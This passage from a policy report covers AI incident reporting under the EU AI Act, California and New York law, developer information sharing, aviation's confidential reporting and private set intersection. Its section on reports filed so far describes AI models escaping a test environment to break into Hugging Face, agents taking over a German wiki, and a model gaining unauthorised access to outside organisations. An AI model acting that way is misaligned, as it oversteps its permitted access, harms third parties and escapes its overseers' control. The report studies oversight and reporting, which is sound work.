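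OpenRouter also can't see models that people run on their own machines. Its figures for open-weight models cover customers who send their prompts to outside companies, so they leave out users such as a hospital that runs its own model to keep patient data in the building.

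## What deployers must report, and to whom

A developer that relies on volunteers hears only from people who choose to write in, but a law can require organisations to report harm. From December 2027, the EU's 2024 AI Act will require this of some deployers. A hospital, for example, will have to inform the company that made its AI system and a national authority. Nobody will have to inform the developer of the underlying model unless that developer also made the system.

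### Who owes what under the AI Act

The reporting rules depend on who counts as a "provider". The provider of an AI system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and then sells it or uses it under their own name. The Act also calls the developer of a general-purpose model a provider, but only of the model. So when a hospital must inform the provider, it must inform the company that made the finished assistant, which may have built it on a model rented from OpenAI or Anthropic.

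Most of the duties cover only "high-risk" systems. Some systems count as high-risk because they serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants or sorting emergency patients by urgency. Others count because they are part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, as many medical devices do.

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the following:

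- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined and that industry has widely criticised them.

| Duty | Who owes it | Who receives the information | When it applies |
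|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the system and report problems (Article 26(5)) | Deployers of high-risk systems | The system's maker and the national authority | 2 December 2027 for listed purposes, 2 August 2028 for products |
| Collect data on performance after sale (Article 72) | Makers of high-risk systems | The maker itself | Formally since 2 August 2026, in practice from the dates above |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Makers of high-risk systems | The national authority | The same as Article 72 |
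| Track and report serious incidents (Article 55) | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that the EU adopted in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the rules on what counts as high-risk and on what deployers must do, but not Articles 72 and 73, which are in another chapter. So artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives a start date of 2 August 2026. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that defines them won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The most natural reading is that nobody owes a report under Article 73 yet.

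Many systems will remain exempt for longer. If a maker puts a high-risk system on the market before the new dates, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. According to the Omnibus's preamble, the maker can even keep selling copies of the same version. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital that buys a triage assistant in November 2027 and doesn't change it might never have to report on it. An assistant that runs on a rented model will probably change before long, though it is open to dispute whether a new model counts as a significant change in design.

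The European Commission asked for comments on draft guidance for Article 73 in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), but the final version had not appeared by July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring after sale, which would give makers three months to prepare.

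### One patient's fever, if the assistant is high-risk

Suppose the patient from the scheduling example has had her first chemotherapy. A week later she tells the hospital's assistant that she has a fever of 39 degrees and wants to move her scan. Fever after chemotherapy can be a sign of a life-threatening infection, so she should get medical help at once. The assistant wishes her a quick recovery and offers a slot the following week. Two days later an ambulance brings her in with sepsis, and she spends nine days in intensive care.

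An assistant that only books appointments is probably not high-risk. But suppose it is now 2028, and the hospital bought this one from a software company that sells it for sorting emergency patients as well as for booking. The report would then travel like this:

1. The hospital immediately informs the software company. It then informs any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. If it can't reach the company, it takes over the company's duty to report, as the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out.
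2. The software company looks for a link between the assistant and the harm. It must report to the authority as soon as it finds one or considers one reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after it or the hospital became aware of the incident. If the patient had died, the limit would be 10 days. For a disruption of critical infrastructure it is two.
3. The company investigates and corrects the fault. Before it has informed the authority, it may not alter the assistant in a way that could hide the cause.
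4. The authority has seven days to decide what to do, and it notifies the Commission.

The model's developer is not part of this chain. The software company may well contact the developer if it suspects the model is at fault, but it would be quicker to instruct the assistant to tell patients with a fever to ring the emergency number. That fix protects the company's own customers but doesn't change the model or the booking assistants that other companies have built on it.

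The Act mostly requires information to pass from the developer to the software company. The developer must give documentation of what its model can and can't do to companies that build on it. Under Article 72, the software company must collect data on how its assistant performs, some of which may come from hospitals. No article requires it to send any of this data to the developer.

In the original example, the hospital built the assistant itself, so it would be both provider and deployer. It would still have to report to the authority, but its duty to inform the provider would not require it to tell any other company about the fever.

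The model's developer is sure to be informed only if it made the whole system. If OpenAI sold hospitals its own triage assistant, the hospitals would have to inform OpenAI as the provider. Under the Omnibus, OpenAI would then report to the AI Office, which would pass the information to a national authority. This rule has exceptions, including one for medical devices, whose makers mostly report harm to health under the EU's device rules. The AI Act additionally requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

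Article 26 requires the hospital to keep the assistant's logs, where it controls them, for at least six months, but the developer typically deletes its own copy within 30 days. If the hospital takes six weeks to connect the sepsis with the chat, the developer can investigate only with the records the hospital chooses to send.

### The same fever, if the assistant is not high-risk

If the hospital's assistant only books appointments, Articles 26, 72 and 73 don't apply, and neither the hospital nor a software company has to report anything under the AI Act, even though the patient is just as ill. National patient safety rules may require the hospital to record what happened, but those rules exist to improve hospitals, and the hospital might write "delayed treatment" without mentioning an AI model.

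Article 55 still imposes a duty on developers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The article, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these developers to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The definition of a serious incident isn't limited to high-risk systems, so the developer could have to report the fever even though the hospital, which knows about it, doesn't have to.

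The developer would probably never find out. If it still had a transcript, it would see a polite exchange about a scan. The developer already has a duty to report, but the deployers who could supply the facts have no duty to tell the developer. The postponed rules won't change that for ordinary assistants, and even deployers of high-risk ones will report to someone other than the developer.

### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

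The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer should keep track of incidents, which Article 55 does not. Signing is voluntary and gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

The Code's Measure 3.5 commits signatories to monitoring their models after release, and gives examples of how to do it. They include:

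- collecting feedback from users
- offering anonymous reporting channels and incident forms
- talking regularly with the people a model affects
- logging inputs and outputs, or analysing metadata, in ways that preserve privacy
- gathering information about breaches of the model's usage rules
- searching public forums, social media and software repositories for patterns of use

Signatories have to take these examples into account but don't have to adopt any particular one. If a developer runs its own products on the model, it must monitor the model in those products too. A tool like Clio seems to fit the Code well, but a much weaker programme consisting mainly of a feedback form might too.

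Measure 9.1 suggests that developers learn about incidents by reading police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and by making it easier for downstream companies, users and other third parties to report to them or to the authorities. This is the closest European rules come to a channel from the hospital to the developer. The measure binds only the developer, which has to consider opening the channel, so the hospital is free not to use it.

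The Code also sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office. Developers have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must then update the office on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

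These deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. A developer that monitors closely will therefore have to file more reports than one that knows little about its customers, which gives developers a reason to monitor less. The commitment to monitor is meant to counter this incentive, but the AI Office would find it hard to prove that a developer should have known about a single incident, such as one patient's fever.

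The Code also covers near misses, which the Act doesn't mention. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that a developer must reassess its whole safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks have become unacceptable. In the hospital's case, if a nurse had noticed the patient's message in time and rung her, nobody would have been harmed, but the developer could have learned just as much.

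### California and New York

California and New York have also passed laws that require reports, but only from developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
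| To whom | The AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury | 72 hours |
| What deployers must tell the developer | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

California's reporting threshold is far higher than Europe's, and a badly handled booking that left a woman in intensive care would not meet it. A "critical safety incident" means harm from a catastrophic risk, a death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, a death or injury after the developer loses control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion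 in damage.

A Californian report can also be short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Members of the public can use the same channel, so a hospital could choose to report a catastrophe. Large developers must also send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state, normally every three months.

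New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than most of the European ones, but the EU allows just two days for critical infrastructure, and its definition covers many harms that neither state would want reported. Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* is therefore only partly right to argue that New York's deadline is more demanding than anything European companies face at home.

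The American laws are simpler than the European one because they don't cover deployers. A developer in California must report what it discovers, but the state doesn't help it discover anything. This approach is defensible for the events these laws target, such as the theft of a model, which its developer is likely to notice. It works less well for a catastrophe that begins in a customer's product.

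### What customers owe by contract

Developers could use contracts to get what the law doesn't give them. Every business customer agrees to a usage policy that lists forbidden uses, and to terms that make the customer responsible for the people who use its product. For example, if a patient misuses a hospital's assistant, the developer can hold the hospital responsible and cut off its access if it does nothing, as OpenAI does with its zero-data-retention customers.

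Such terms deal more with what the customer must prevent than with what it must disclose. For instance, OpenAI's business terms require customers to tell the company promptly about unauthorised access to their accounts. The hospital would have to report a stolen key, which harms OpenAI as well, but that requirement doesn't cover a patient who got bad advice from an assistant that was working as usual.

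Data-protection law also requires developers to report some incidents to deployers. If the developer processes the hospital's data and loses some of it, the GDPR requires the developer to tell the hospital without undue delay.

Contracts are weakest for models that anyone can download. Meta's policy for its Llama models asks people to report violations, bugs and risky outputs, but Meta can do little to make them report because it often doesn't know who runs a copy.

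A developer could require customers to report serious harm that the model may have contributed to. For a hospital, it would be enough to start with the model's version, the task, the kind of error and the outcome, without quoting the patient. The hospital might write, "The assistant rebooked a patient who mentioned a fever after chemotherapy, and she developed sepsis." Even this might identify her to someone who knows the hospital, so the developer would have to restrict who reads it. The hospital would also want to know what else the developer might do with the information.

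Large developers have the bargaining power to insist on such reports, as Anthropic's 30-day retention rule showed, though Anthropic relented after many businesses refused. A short form about harm that has already happened would reveal much less than a month of everyone's conversations. The developer would also learn from it what happened to the patient, which retained conversations don't show.

Reporting requirements are hard to enforce because a developer can't easily tell when a customer has failed to report something, and it is reluctant to punish a paying hospital for a missing form. A customer that fears losing access may also leave out the worst cases. A contract would probably work better if the developer promised in it that an honest report would not by itself lead to suspension.

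### Reports filed so far

The AI Office doesn't publish the incident reports it receives, so the public record contains only the handful of cases that companies and officials have chosen to confirm. The best documented involve OpenAI's own agents.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). OpenAI also informed the AI Office. Arnold and Llerena argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the incident shows that better rules on sharing information are needed. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the EU AI Act did make this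 incident reportable, but that future ones may fall outside it.

The next case came to light in September. OpenAI's agents had posted some 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, an openly editable wiki for German-speaking programmers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). The agents had taken over the site in May. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesman confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent an incident report. The Commission did not say when the report had arrived or which legal article it fell under.

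Hennis doubts that OpenAI was required to file this report. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and chatter on a neglected wiki hardly counts as serious harm to property. Constantin (2026) also notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the Code sets no deadline for this kind of event. OpenAI may have filed because it had just promised to disclose more, and because staying silent on a technicality would have looked bad.

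In another case, a Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office had received no formal report from OpenAI about a security incident called "RubyGems", though it knew about the incident and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it must be reported.

By October the AI Office had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient. It asked both companies for information about security, outside evaluation and "monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain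 under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these events.

No official count for Europe has followed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office presented a review of developments, including incidents, to the Act's advisory forum on 16 November. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that developers' reports themselves are exempt from public-records requests.

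These cases are a poor test of whether developers can learn about harm in their customers' products. OpenAI could investigate the Hugging Face break-in from its own records, and the victim was a technology company that noticed the intrusion and announced it. If a customer's product harmed a hospital patient with a fever, the developer could not investigate from its own records, and the patient could not detect the problem and announce it.

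### Whether people would report

Medicine has had reporting systems for decades, but most harm from medicines still goes unreported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of side effects in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006). In the median study, 94% of side effects never reached the reporting system. For serious reactions, the median share unreported was 80% in general practice and 95% in hospitals.

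Reporting of medical device problems was even worse at first. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of device problems to the Food and Drug Administration, and that they were less likely to report the more serious ones. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths to the agency and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. That law resembles Article 26(5), but a device's manufacturer usually controls the design of the whole product, while a company that builds an AI assistant on another developer's model can't retrain that model.

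Reporting can be useful even at these rates if many people run into the same fault. Suppose each case has a 6% chance of producing a report, in line with the drug studies. If 100 hospitals each have a patient like the one with the fever, the chance that at least one hospital reports it is 99.8% (1 − 0.94¹⁰⁰). With only 10 such patients, the chance falls to 46%. At the 1% rate for devices, 100 cases would have only a 63% chance of producing at least one report.

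The calculation also assumes that somebody sees the reports together. Six reports about the same model could go to six software companies and the authorities of six countries, each of which would see a single odd case. The developer could recognise the pattern but might receive none of the reports. Nobody could use the number of reports to work out how often a model fails either, because a rise may only mean that more people have heard of the form.

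Elena Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues reviewed studies of why health workers don't report drug side effects (2009) and found that the most common reason was a mistaken belief about what to report, especially that only severe reactions count. Many health workers also said they lacked the time or were unsure that the drug had caused the reaction. This uncertainty will probably be worse with AI. A doctor can suspect a new pill, but a nurse who admits a patient with sepsis may not know that the patient wrote to a chatbot two days earlier.

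Lawyers tend to worry more about liability. A hospital that reports a harmful reply creates written evidence that a patient could use in court. The Code states that reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and the Commission repeats this in its template for incidents with general-purpose models. The statement helps with appearances, but it doesn't grant immunity or stop a court from asking for the facts behind the report. But failing to report can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance*, and a hidden incident looks much worse in court than a reported one.

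Trade secrets are a weaker objection to reporting itself, because the AI Act requires authorities to keep information confidential and California keeps the reports out of public view. But this also means other hospitals and developers can't learn from the reports unless the authority publishes useful information from them or the companies share it themselves.

Small firms have a better case, because a clinic that buys a triage assistant may have to deal with patient-safety rules, data-protection law and the AI Act after a single incident. The EU has tried to limit this burden. Makers can send an incomplete report first, monitoring only has to be proportionate to the risk, and companies that already report under equivalent EU laws have to file AI Act reports only for breaches of fundamental rights. For smaller companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of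 turnover. A clinic that only uses the system also has less to do than its maker, because it can pass on what it knows and leave the investigation to the maker.

The rules may also cover the wrong kind of event. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that one system fails once and causes one harm. The article focuses on AI systems that interact, as thousands of agents did on the German wiki, but many small failures in an ordinary product cause a similar problem. If the hospital's assistant sends 400 people to scans without telling them to fast, each loses a morning but nobody suffers serious harm, so the hospital would not have to report the failures.

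Nobody yet knows which reporting design works best for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no comprehensive analysis of which design choices suit which aims, and at the time only China and the EU had made such reporting mandatory. The drug and device figures suggest starting with a short form, clear examples of what to report, and one place that collects reports about the same model. The AI Act provides for a template, but reports about high-risk systems go to the authority of the country where the harm occurred.

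## How organisations share incidents and threats

A hospital's report about the patient with the fever might never leave the national authority that receives it, even though other hospitals use assistants built on the same model. Companies, researchers and governments have therefore set up voluntary ways to warn one another. People often call everything they share an "incident", but the word covers four different things, which raise different privacy problems:

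| | Example | What others need to know | Private information it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident: harm happened | The assistant offers a patient with a fever a slot next week, and she develops sepsis | The model's version, the task, the error and the outcome | Her health and her hospital |
| Near miss: harm almost happened | A nurse notices the message in time and rings her | The same, plus what prevented the harm | Her health, and which member of staff slipped up |
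| Flaw: harm could happen | A tester finds that the assistant overlooks symptoms in any message that asks for a booking | The exact steps that reproduce the fault, and which other products have it | Often none, if the tester invented the patient |
| Threat indicator: a sign of a particular attacker | The internet address from which a thief uses the hospital's stolen key | The exact address, within hours | The identity of a suspect, who may be innocent |

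A hospital can usually leave a patient's words out of a report on an incident or near miss, but a report on a flaw in an AI model has to include the exact prompt. Attackers could use that prompt to exploit the flaw, so the first recipients have to keep it secret for a while.

Threat indicators, such as IP addresses, are the hardest kind of shared information to reconcile with privacy because they are useful only if they single someone out. If an attacker works through a hijacked home computer, the IP address belongs to a person who did nothing wrong.

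Other industries define incidents differently. In aviation, a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an "incident", but it is an "accident" if it burns them, as *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) explains. The EU's AI Act does not count near misses as incidents, but *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) found that other security-critical sectors do.

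### Warnings between developers

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI support the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit. In March 2025 all six companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as particular attackers, and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving safeguards.

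If Anthropic found a prompt that made Claude ignore its safeguards, it could send the prompt to OpenAI and Google. Those companies could test it on their own models and train classifiers to catch it, without learning which customer wrote it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reported that members had shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The update gave no numbers and no example of a flaw that a member had fixed because of a warning. The text of the agreement isn't public either, so outsiders mostly have to rely on the Forum's own claim that it works.

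The most specific example is in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, against the owner's terms. This shows that competitors can cooperate on a problem that costs all of them money, but it is weaker evidence that a company would warn the others about something embarrassing.

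The agreement has no category for harm to users or for near misses, even though the Forum argues that near misses suit voluntary sharing better than mandatory reports. The hospital and smaller developers aren't parties to the agreement, though the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI publish threat reports about misuse they have found. These usually describe an attacker's methods without identifying individual users. Policymakers rely on these reports. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director cited reports from Google and Anthropic to tell Congress that attackers were already using advanced models. But each company chooses which cases to publish, and when. A report that appears after an investigation can teach others about a technique, but it comes too late to stop someone who is already using a stolen key.

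### Public records of harm

The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers launched in 2020, collects cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a case, and editors review it before publication. In May 2024 the database held 657 incidents, while a similar collection called AIAAIC held 905, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Neither offered people an incentive to report, and the two recorded different details, so they can't simply be combined.

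The database also has a category for "variants", which *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) introduced for further cases with the same cause, kind of harm and system. Variants suit AI products well, because a second hospital whose assistant overlooked a fever could add its case to the first, and readers would see that the fault was not limited to one hospital.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that automatically finds incidents in news articles. In 2025 it also published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident, such as the kind of harm and the people affected. If governments adopt it, regulators in different countries could compare their reports. The framework doesn't require anyone to report incidents, and it doesn't create a place to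 send reports.

Public incident collections do little further harm to privacy when they repeat what newspapers have already printed. Relying on newspapers also means that they mostly contain incidents journalists find interesting. A chatbot that insults a celebrity will probably appear several times, but the patient's missed fever will appear only if she or the hospital talks to the press.

### Reporting a flaw before someone exploits it

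Software companies have a better-established routine for reporting flaws. A researcher tells the maker privately, gives it time to fix the problem and then publishes. A public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures gives each flaw a number, so that people can tell when they are discussing the same one. The list had 141,076 entries by 2020.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for general-purpose AI. Researchers would file a standard flaw report that gives the system's version and the steps to reproduce the problem. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and would promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow the rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone it affects, because a prompt that defeats one company's model often works on others.

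The tester might first suspect that the hospital's instructions to its assistant caused the fault. If the same fault appeared in three booking assistants from different companies, the centre could alert all three companies and the model's developer. The tester would have to reproduce the fault with an invented patient, but no real chat would need to leave the hospital.

The legal promise matters because many developers' terms forbid users to get around safeguards, which researchers must do to show that the safeguards fail. The comparison with software is less convincing for repairs. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code and check that the attack no longer works, but after a developer retrains a model against one jailbreak, a slightly different wording may still succeed. Publishing on a fixed date could therefore expose a flaw that the developer has not fully repaired.

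### What the Paris Call promises

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies meeting in Paris signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) initially listed six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated the next day, lists nine countries, now including the United Kingdom and Japan, and nine companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

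That criticism seems fair for the part on alerts. The signatories declare themselves "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents the same way and sharing timely information about serious ones. They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadline or format and name no office to receive alerts. The governments' promise of confidential channels for whistleblowers is firmer.

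The declaration has a wider scope than the Forum's agreement. It covers serious cyber incidents, loss of control over AI and "material precursor signals of serious harm", which would include some near misses. It mentions sharing between governments as well as between companies. However, it would probably not cover a delay in a patient's treatment.

### How aviation gets people to admit mistakes

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport after a misunderstanding between the pilots and air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines (NASA, 2021).

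The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a confidential reporting programme. It asked the space agency NASA to run it, because pilots were unlikely to admit mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the procedure.

A pilot who has descended too low describes the event on a form with a strip that contains their name and contact details. NASA checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. If it doesn't, NASA's analysts can contact the pilot with questions before NASA time-stamps the strip and sends it back without keeping a copy. NASA also removes everything else that might identify the people involved, so the pilot has the only proof of who filed the report. It warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards.

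That proof is valuable because the FAA will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence for the violation, on four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

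This immunity is limited. The FAA may not use the confidential report itself as evidence, but it can still record a violation if it learns of the event from another source, such as radar. NASA also forwards reports of crimes and accidents with the names on them. The FAA stated in 2021 that NASA had never breached confidentiality.

The system had accepted almost 580,000 reports from pilots and others by the time *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* appeared. Deaths per passenger mile fell 81-fold between 1970 and 2020. Much of that decline came from better aircraft, training and air traffic control, and nobody can say how much came from the reports.

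No organisation in AI plays the role that NASA plays in aviation incident reporting. NASA bars the reporting system's analysts from holding ongoing jobs with the FAA or airlines. The Frontier Model Forum depends on the companies that the reports would be about, and the EU's AI Office can fine them. Immunity would also protect people who report AI incidents less than it protects pilots. A pilot fears losing a licence, and one regulator can remove that fear. A nurse who reports an AI assistant's mistake is more likely to worry about the hospital's management or a lawsuit, and an AI regulator can't protect the nurse from either.

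Pilots are also more likely than nurses to recognise an incident, and because they fly the same routes as the next crew, they have a strong interest in that crew not repeating it.

Anonymising reports is also harder for AI developers than for pilots. There are many thousands of pilots, so describing one as "the captain of a medium-sized jet" does little to identify them, but a report from "a developer of a leading AI model" has only a handful of possible authors. An AI report may also contain the words of a patient who never agreed to take part, whereas pilots mostly report their own conduct.

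Parts of the aviation system would still work for AI. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests that the AI Act follow an approach similar to the EU's aviation rules, which combine mandatory and voluntary reports with protection for the people who file them. A national patient-safety body could do for hospitals what NASA does for aviation, as long as it passed reports on to developers with identifying details removed.

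### Sector centres for cyber threats

Banks, hospitals and water companies share signs of cyberattacks through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), each of which usually serves one industry. If the hospital discovered the IP address from which a thief was using its stolen key, it could send the address to Health-ISAC, the centre for healthcare. The centre could pass the address on without naming the hospital, and other members could block it automatically without needing to know anything about the hospital's patients.

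In the United States, a 2015 law protects companies from liability for sharing threat information in the approved way, exempts the sharing of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law, and shields what companies send the government from public-records requests (Mayer Brown, 2025). Before sharing, companies must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat.

The law has become unreliable because Congress has let it lapse and renewed it for short periods since its original ten-year term ended in 2025. It is due to expire again on 11 December 2026 (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House of Representatives' version of the annual defence bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate's would not.

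The US government also wants an information-sharing centre for AI, which was still in development in February 2026 (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). It would be the first such centre to cover a technology instead of an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In July the White House announced a separate group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing centres, and Meserole told Congress much the same. They are probably right about stolen keys and malicious software, because the hospital already has a centre whose members know what to do with an address.

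Methods for sharing cybersecurity threats fit the misuse of AI models less well. Every firewall can block an internet address, but there is no standard way to describe a suspicious series of prompts, and two developers may disagree about whether it is an attack. A bank that shares an attacker's address is usually reporting an outsider, whereas a developer that shares a malicious account is reporting its own customer, to whom it has made promises about privacy, and the evidence against that customer may be a classifier's output.

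### Comparing lists without showing them

Two developers who want to know whether the same attacker has accounts with both of them can compare hashes instead of showing each other their lists of banned users. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same email address always gives the same string, and nobody can run the calculation backwards, so the developers can exchange strings and look for matches.

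The weakness of hashing is that the recipient can guess the original data. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and one modern graphics card can hash several billion a second. A developer that received a list of hashed phone numbers could hash every possible number and recover the whole list in seconds. The same attack works on names and most email addresses, but not on long random identifiers. Adding a secret key to the calculation stops outsiders from guessing, but a partner who has the key can still do it.

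Private set intersection is a better method. In one version, each developer turns its accounts into numbers and disguises them by raising them to a secret power. Suppose both keep only the remainder after dividing by 47. Developer A's secret power is 3 and Developer B's is 7:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts, as numbers | 2 and 3 | 3 and 7 |
| After applying its own secret power | 8 and 27 | 25 and 9 |
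| After the other developer applies its power too | 12 and 21 | 21 and 24 |

For account 3, Developer A calculates 3³ = 27 and sends it to B. B calculates 27⁷, which leaves a remainder of 21. B also calculates 3⁷, which leaves 25, and A calculates 25³, which also leaves 21. The order of the two powers makes no difference, so an account on both lists always ends up as the same number. If B returns A's numbers in their original order, A can tell that its second account is the match. A also learns that B has one other banned account, but not which one.

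With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret powers by trial and error. Real systems use numbers so large that no known method on an ordinary computer can find them in a useful time.

Guessing is still possible, but it is harder to hide. With plain hashes, a dishonest developer can test billions of phone numbers on its own machines. With this method, it has to include each guess in the list it sends to the other developer, who can count the entries and refuse a list of ten million. A short list of guesses would still get through, so a developer could find out whether a rival had banned a particular journalist by adding the journalist's address to its list.

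The same method could help with an attacker who spreads a few requests across accounts at ten companies. If the companies compared the internet addresses in their records, they would find the shared one, unless the attacker used a different address for each account. A match could also be innocent, because office networks and privacy services put many people behind one address.

Both methods find only exact matches. They can catch jailbreak prompts that people copy word for word from the internet, as many of WildChat's users did. But changing a single comma changes the hash completely, so neither method would catch an attacker who rewords the prompt each time. Comparing prompts by meaning would catch such an attacker, but it would also reveal more about the text.

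A match can do harm even if the cryptography works. If one developer bans a novelist by mistake and the others treat the match as proof, the novelist could lose access to every leading model and not know whom to ask for a correction. Developers should have their own staff review a matched account rather than ban it automatically.

### Why companies stay silent

Companies worry about competition law because it restricts what rivals may tell one another and agree on. An agreement to cut off the same customers could look like a boycott, even if the customers are criminals. Just Security, a legal website, argues that uncertainty about the law deters useful cooperation on AI security. American companies can ask the competition authorities for advice, but an answer often takes months.

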